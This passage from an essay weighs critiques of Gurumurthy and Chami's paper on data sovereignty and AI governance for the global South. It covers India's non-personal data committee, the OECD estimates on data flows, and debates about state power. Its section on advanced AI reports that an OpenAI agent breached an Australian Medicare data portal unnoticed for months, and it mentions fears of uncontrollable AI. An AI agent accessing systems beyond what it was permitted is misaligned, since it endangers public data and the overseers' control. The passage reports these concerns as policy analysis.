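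India came close to trying this. In September 2019, a month before the paper came out, the government appointed an expert committee on non-personal data under Kris Gopalakrishnan, a co-founder of the software company Infosys. One member was Parminder Jeet Singh of IT for Change. He had published an article that year on community ownership of data with Jai Vipra, who gave editorial help on the FES paper.

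The committee's first draft, from July 2020, divided non-personal data into public, private and community data. A community would have rights in the data it generated and would exercise them through a trustee. Companies above a certain size would register as "data businesses" and disclose the kinds of data they held. Government bodies, citizens' groups and other companies could then request data for security, public benefit or business, and a new regulator would settle disputes. For example, farmers in one district could ask, through a trustee, for the soil readings an agribusiness company had collected from their fields.

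Technology companies and American business groups objected that compulsory sharing would expose trade secrets and discourage investment, since a company has less reason to pay for thousands of soil sensors if a competitor can ask for the readings. Privacy advocates worried that someone with a second dataset can often work out whom anonymous records describe. Critics also asked who counts as a community. A district's farmers include landowners and tenants, whose interests in a soil map may conflict, and a trustee close to the government might serve neither group.

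In its revised draft of December 2020, the committee gave up its most contested proposal, compulsory sharing for business purposes. It concentrated instead on "high-value datasets" for public benefit, which a government body or non-profit trustee would manage. The abandoned proposal would have done the most to help start-ups, and so to advance Gurumurthy and Chami's aim of breaking the big firms' hold on intelligence capital.

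Even the weaker version did not become law. In 2021 a parliamentary committee proposed including non-personal data in the pending data protection bill, but the government withdrew the bill in 2022, and the 2023 Act covers only personal data. A 2022 draft policy would have opened up government datasets but only encouraged companies to add theirs.

India now tries to increase the supply of data and computing power rather than force companies to share what they hold. Its IndiaAI programme, which the cabinet approved in 2024, subsidises compute and runs AIKosh, an online library of datasets and models. In farming, the central government is building AgriStack, a set of digital registers of farmers, plots and crops, which the states maintain to a common design. The state of Telangana opened its own agricultural data exchange in 2023. These projects resemble the paper's public pools and, to some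 extent, its division of control between central and local bodies, but they don't require agribusiness companies to share any of their data, such as soil readings.

Rich jurisdictions have done more than poorer ones to force companies to share data. The European Union's Digital Markets Act requires the dominant search engine to offer rivals access to search data on fair terms, and in September 2025 a US judge ordered Google to share some of its search data with competitors. Both are competition measures, and nothing connects them with the paper.

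The Indian committee is the most likely case of real influence, though the credit belongs to IT for Change rather than to this paper, because the committee already existed when the paper came out. Someone from IT for Change sat on the committee, and its drafts used the language of community rights that the organisation had been promoting. But that person was one of several members, so this does not prove who contributed which idea.

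### Control of transnational firms

The last proposal is a list of national measures and an international one. Gurumurthy and Chami want owners of essential AI patents to license them to everyone on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. They also want audits of algorithms and limits on both the profiling of individuals and foreign investment that absorbs local start-ups.

Patent licensing has made little progress. In 2023 the European Commission proposed rules for patents that firms must use to meet a technical standard, mostly in phones and other connected devices, but it abandoned the proposal in 2025. A duty to license patents may also do little to widen access to AI, because it does not cover trade secrets. Companies usually keep their most valuable models and training methods secret rather than disclose them in patents.

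India tightened its rules on foreign investment in April 2020, but only for investors from countries with which it shares a land border, chiefly China. It still welcomed investment from Silicon Valley, even if that investment risked being extractive. Facebook announced that same month that it would put $5.7 billion into Jio Platforms, the digital arm of India's largest private company, and Google followed with $4.5 billion in July.

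The proposal for audits has had more success, at least in Europe. The EU's Digital Services Act makes the largest platforms pay for a yearly independent audit and lets regulators demand explanations of their algorithms. A 2025 law in Karnataka, IT for Change's home state, is closer to the paper's concerns. It requires platforms to tell gig workers how automated systems affect their work and to give reasons before ending their contracts. Karnataka can impose these requirements partly because no worldwide trade rule shields algorithms from inspection, which makes the American reversal of 2023 more important than it looked. The law resembles what Gurumurthy and Chami asked for, but there is no evidence that it came from their paper.

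Gurumurthy and Chami look to a UN treaty on business and human rights to deal with companies that escape national law. In 2014 the UN Human Rights Council voted 20 to 14, with 13 abstentions, to start negotiating one. India and China voted for it, and the United States, Germany, France, Britain and Japan voted against. By 2019 the process had "not gathered momentum", which Gurumurthy and Chami blame on the clout of transnational corporations. The 2014 vote suggests that the governments of the countries where many of those corporations are based were also unwilling to negotiate.

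The talks have moved slowly, and states were still negotiating a draft at the eleventh session in October 2025. The treaty would oblige governments to hold companies liable for human rights abuses and to help victims sue across borders. It could matter a great deal to a dissident whom police found with the help of a foreign firm's software, but the farmer who pays too much for potassium would first have to persuade a court that a high price violates a human right.

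## Those who see the problem differently

### Data colonialism and decolonial AI

Other writers reached conclusions like Gurumurthy and Chami's through history. In *The Costs of Connection* (2019), the media scholars Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias describe what they call data colonialism, in which companies record people's dealings with one another and turn the records into something they can sell. *Re-networking digital infrastructure*, a text from 4S, an international society for the study of science, applies this idea to the global South, where platforms take personal and cultural data from communities and so continue an old pattern of exploitation.

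The idea brings culture and local knowledge into a debate that Gurumurthy and Chami conduct mostly in terms of economic power. Its weakness is the comparison with colonial seizure, because a company can copy a farmer's soil readings without depriving the farmer of them, as a colonial power did when it seized a field. Whether the copying does harm depends on what the company does next, so assessing it requires looking at seed prices and credit terms, as Gurumurthy and Chami do. Mejias proposed the Non-Aligned Technology Movement in 2020, and their programme is closest to the strand of it in which governments would regain power over infrastructure and data flows.

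Mohamed, Png and Isaac (2020) wrote *Decolonial AI* for the people who build AI, and two of the three worked at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. They use "coloniality" for the patterns of power that outlast colonial rule, and they want researchers to question their own assumptions, learn from the people AI affects and form political ties with them. One of their examples blurs the line between misrecognition and maldistribution. A widely used American program chose patients for extra care based on their past health spending, and it turned away Black patients more often than white ones. Mohamed and colleagues connect this bias with health systems that put saving money first when they chose software.

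Mohamed and colleagues also warn against dividing the world too neatly into North and South, or powerful and oppressed. Their advice does less to address ownership, since DeepMind could follow all of it and still belong to Google.

Png (2022), in *At the Tensions of South and North*, examined what happens once people from the South are included in AI governance. Png borrows the phrase "paradox of participation" from development studies to describe how an institution can include more people while the harm to them continues, because others still set the agenda and control the money. For example, international AI initiatives often ask civil society groups for advice without paying them. Png recommends giving Southern governments and groups defined roles in challenging unfair rules, judging what counts as harm and proposing other ways to govern.

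Png also lists more harms than Gurumurthy and Chami do, including mining for the minerals in computer hardware and the testing of unfinished systems where the law is weak. For example, the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica used its election tools in Kenya and Nigeria before using them in Western democracies.

The Carnegie Endowment (2024), a mainstream think tank in Washington, took up the argument about power. It wrote that others often treat the global South as a market of users, and that the global South often sees itself that way too. The legal scholars Mudeyi and Effoduh (2025), in *TWAILing AI Governance*, warned of a cycle of technological dependency and linked to "Decolonial AI" and Png's paper.

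There is little evidence that many people read Gurumurthy and Chami's paper, or of how it was received. EngageMedia's *What is the problem with AI governance today?*, which comes from a research project for civil society in Southeast Asia, recommends the paper as further reading beneath a video of Chami. So the paper circulated among campaigners with similar concerns, but that is weak evidence of wider influence.

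### Principles that become law

Defenders of ethics principles can answer that critics gave up on the principles too early. People have to agree on a norm before anyone can enforce it, and years of drafting gave legislators wording they could use. The best evidence is the EU, whose 2019 guidelines were voluntary and, if Thomas Metzinger's account is right, had their red lines removed by industry. Five years later the EU adopted the AI Act, which refers to those guidelines in its preamble and bans several uses of AI, including some forms of social scoring (rating people by their behaviour).

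The Act also has penalties, so it is not ethics-washing. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. Four months is too short a time to know how the Commission will use this power against a large firm.

Human rights lawyers can add that much of the necessary law already exists, including in poorer countries. Png describes how the Nubian Rights Forum and the Kenya Human Rights Commission challenged their government's new digital identity system in court, citing the rights to privacy, equality and non-discrimination in Kenya's constitution. In January 2020 the High Court stopped the government from collecting DNA and location data for the system and required a proper legal framework before the system went ahead.

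The structural critics reply that poorer states lack the EU's leverage. The EU has about 450 million mostly well-off consumers, and few companies can afford to lose them. A small African state could copy the clause on fines, but a company that earned little there could leave instead of paying. Even the EU has this problem. In 2024 Meta withheld a new AI model from it and blamed unpredictable regulation. The Kenyan case doesn't settle the matter, because the defendant was Kenya's own government, which could not leave.

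Poorer countries may still benefit if companies find it cheaper to follow the EU's rules everywhere. That would be better than having no rules, but these countries would hardly be governing themselves, because the EU would have written the rules.

Countries could gain some leverage by acting together, so this part of the disagreement is practical. The two sides differ more deeply on what AI law is for. A company can obey the whole AI Act and keep all its data and profits. Someone who starts from human rights may see that as a question for tax or competition law, but for Gurumurthy and Chami it is the main question.

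### The case for open data flows

Supporters of open data flows think data sovereignty would hurt the countries it is meant to help. A start-up in Accra can rent servers and software from abroad on the day it opens. If its customers' data may not leave Ghana, it has to pay for local storage, which may cost more. A large American company can build a data centre in each country, so a localisation law may even protect it from smaller rivals. At a UN forum, Nermine El Saadany of the Internet Society, a non-profit that promotes an open internet, warned that such policies threaten to fragment the internet (IGF, *Protecting Internet data flows in trade policy initiatives*, 2024).

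The most useful estimates are in the OECD's *Economic Implications of Data Regulation* (2025). Its economists combined a business survey with statistical analysis and a model of world trade, then calculated what would happen if every country adopted the same policy.

| Policy adopted everywhere | Change in world GDP | Who is most affected |
|---|---|---|
| No data may leave any country | −4.5% | Rich countries lose most |
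| No rules on data flows at all | nearly −1% | Rich countries lose most, over 2% |
| Open flows with safeguards | +1.77% | Poorer countries gain most, over 4% |
| Existing localisation rules removed | +0.18% | Low-income countries gain over 1% |
| Local storage required, but copies may leave | less than −0.1% | Low-income countries gain if they now have stricter rules |
| Local storage and no transfers, in finance, telecoms and IT services | −0.5% | Rich countries lose most |

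The fourth row is the hardest to reconcile with Gurumurthy and Chami's argument. Low-income countries would gain most from removing data localisation rules because their current rules are stricter. The OECD also found no gain in trust from localisation to offset its costs, partly because data is not necessarily safer in one country than in another.

Other rows give their opponents less support. The loss of 4.5% comes from a total ban, whereas Gurumurthy and Chami want governments to decide sector by sector. ITIF's *Data Flow Data Storage Prohibitions Could Have Sizeable Impact on Global GDP* (2025), a summary by a Washington think tank, confirms that high-income economies would lose most from such a ban. The estimates therefore don't support the claim that every restriction hurts poorer countries most. They also assume that all countries act at once, so they don't show what would happen if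 Ghana acted alone. They come from a model that nobody has checked against what happened in countries that passed such laws.

The model also leaves out the effect of data rules on the digital divide between rich and poor countries, which is what Gurumurthy and Chami care about most. The OECD economists left that question to future work. A government might accept a loss now to build an industry that pays off later, as some governments have done with steel and cars. Sometimes this works, and sometimes the country ends up with an industry that makes expensive goods. Gurumurthy and Chami don't estimate how often it would work with data, so at present only the OECD economists have numbers, and those cover only part of the question.

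The two sides might agree on more than their slogans suggest. Balcázar, Ferracane and Weymouth (2026) distinguish strict localisation from rules that let data leave on conditions, such as the destination meeting certain legal requirements. In the OECD's best scenario, the rules are conditional. On the structural side, *Confronting Data Inequality*, a law article from Columbia, favours experiments such as pooling data and bargaining power, or giving different users access on different terms. A country could try much of this without forbidding data exports.

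Supporters of open flows also have interests. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, observes that American calls for openness partly match the interests of American cloud and AI companies, but adds that this does not make the worry about fragmentation wrong. The same caution applies to a government that calls for sovereignty while favouring a domestic firm.

Milton Mueller, who studies internet policy at Georgia Tech, objects on broader grounds in *Rethinking AI Governance* (2024). He argues that what people call AI is only the latest product of a worldwide system of devices, networks, data and software, so states would have to control nearly all of computing to govern it. He warns that this would do great harm to free speech, competition and innovation, and that the concentration of power could hurt the people who asked for it. Gurumurthy and Chami also refuse to separate AI from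 the digital economy around it, but they conclude that governments need more control over that economy. Mueller's warning about power is harder for them to answer than his other objections.

### Doubts about the state

A government that can order a taxi platform to keep its records in the country can also find out who took a taxi to a protest. The police may get those records more easily from a server in Nairobi than from one in California. Data sovereignty may thus move power from a foreign company to a government that its citizens have more reason to fear.

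There is evidence for this worry. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *The State of AI Ethics Report Volume 4* (2021) includes a press report that Uganda used facial recognition from the Chinese company Huawei against dissenters after protests. It also summarises work by the Indian legal scholar Chinmayi Arun, who is concerned that Southern elites may protect their markets better than their citizens. Trisha Ray, writing for the Observer Research Foundation in New Delhi, links talk of digital colonialism with "cyber sovereignty", which usually means state control over flows of technology and data. A government can cite digital colonialism to justify that control.

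People with very different aims call for collective rights over data. In its summary of submissions on data governance, IT for Change (2026) reports that Iran wants recognition of societies' collective rights over their data. Derechos Digitales, a Latin American digital rights group, makes a similar case for indigenous and other communities. Iran's government has repeatedly cut off the internet during protests, so it matters a great deal whether the government or the community exercises the collective right. Png makes the related point that indigenous peoples' claims to their data can conflict with those of the state they live in.

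*Data was never free*, from the African research centre ACTS, defends digital sovereignty but concedes that states have used it as an excuse for shutdowns and for surveillance of the opposition. It proposes judging sovereignty by whether citizens "benefit from and have rights within" their government's control of data. This is a good test, but somebody independent of the government has to apply it.

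Gurumurthy and Chami's safeguards, such as letting cities run their own systems, are mostly about who is in charge. They would make it harder for one ministry to collect all the data, and might stop a domestic supplier from turning public data into a private monopoly. But city governments also have police, and dividing control among public bodies does not limit what each may do with the data.

The safeguards are therefore not enough. Kenya's courts gave citizens stronger protection, because a judge could order the government to stop. India's 2023 data protection law is a warning, because it lets the central government exempt its own agencies and appoint the members of the board that enforces the law. Gurumurthy and Chami want strong privacy law, and they criticised Google for working on a censored search engine for China, so they are not indifferent to state power. But their case would have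 been stronger if they had made independent oversight a condition of data sovereignty.

Gurumurthy and Chami might reply that citizens now have even less control over foreign companies, which they cannot vote out. That is fair in a democracy with working courts. Elsewhere, a dissident's records may be safer with a foreign company that resists police requests. Gurumurthy and Chami treat the state as the natural representative of its people, whereas many sceptics would judge country by country whether it is.

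### Advanced AI first

Other writers think the most urgent danger is that developers will lose control of very capable AI, or that someone will use it to cause a catastrophe. A country can recover from bad terms of trade, but may not recover from an engineered epidemic or a system that nobody can shut down. Poorer countries would suffer too, and many have weaker hospitals and computer security. On this view, the first task is to impose binding rules on the few companies that build the most advanced models.

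*Can apparent bystanders distinctively shape an outcome?* (2023) makes this case with the global South in mind. Its authors fear that more computing power and data will produce AI that pursues goals at odds with human values. They criticise their own field for assuming that Southern countries can play only a marginal part in preventing this. They argue that India, Singapore and certain coalitions could matter, partly because of how advanced models are built and used and partly because Southern countries have long helped shape international rules.

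Gurumurthy and Chami hardly touch on this danger. That was understandable in 2019, when the systems in the news recommended videos and recognised faces. The omission is harder to excuse in IT for Change's 2026 report, which treats general AI largely as a story that attracts investment, because investors are paying for real technical progress. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimated that models from the American developer Anthropic are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025.

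The failures have also become more serious. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself, breached an Australian Medicare data portal. The government learned of it only in September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor, and one breach is not a catastrophe. But it matters for data sovereignty that a foreign company's software could get into a public data system without the state knowing for months. A law on where to store the data would not have prevented this.

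Mueller disagrees with this group as well. In *The Myth of AGI*, he attributes the fear of artificial general intelligence to three connected fallacies and sees it as a distraction from digital governance. So Gurumurthy and Chami's critics also disagree with each other. The events of 2026 make it difficult to treat loss of control as only a confusion about words, though they don't prove that a catastrophe is coming.

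Structural critics have better replies to concerns about advanced AI than dismissing them. Mohamed and colleagues call the safety of advanced AI a critical issue, but they fault an early set of principles for overlooking that threats to peace first affect conflict zones in developing countries. Structural critics can also object that rules for advanced AI may protect the leading companies, if only those companies can afford to comply. Even a safe system would not improve the farmer's position if it belonged to three firms.

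The conflict is over how widely the technology should spread. Gurumurthy and Chami want many countries to have their own capable AI. Someone who worries about misuse may want fewer places where people can train or download the most dangerous models. Both could support cheap access to an AI model for farming, but they would probably disagree about publishing one that could help design a virus. Evidence about particular models could narrow this disagreement, but it would not settle who should decide how widely to share them.

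Both groups distrust self-regulation and want binding rules. On 18 February 2026, during the AI summit in New Delhi, Gurumurthy spoke on a panel about a multilateral agreement to enforce red lines. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, organised the panel. According to IT for Change, the panel was to discuss unacceptable risks and harms across the whole chain of AI production, and how to enforce commitments against them. Her participation doesn't mean that advanced AI is her top priority.

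On the same day, IT for Change and its partners held their own meeting, "Red Lines to Baselines", with more than 40 organisations, researchers and policy specialists. They wanted to go beyond bans on harmful uses and agree on the political, economic and ecological conditions that any AI system should meet.
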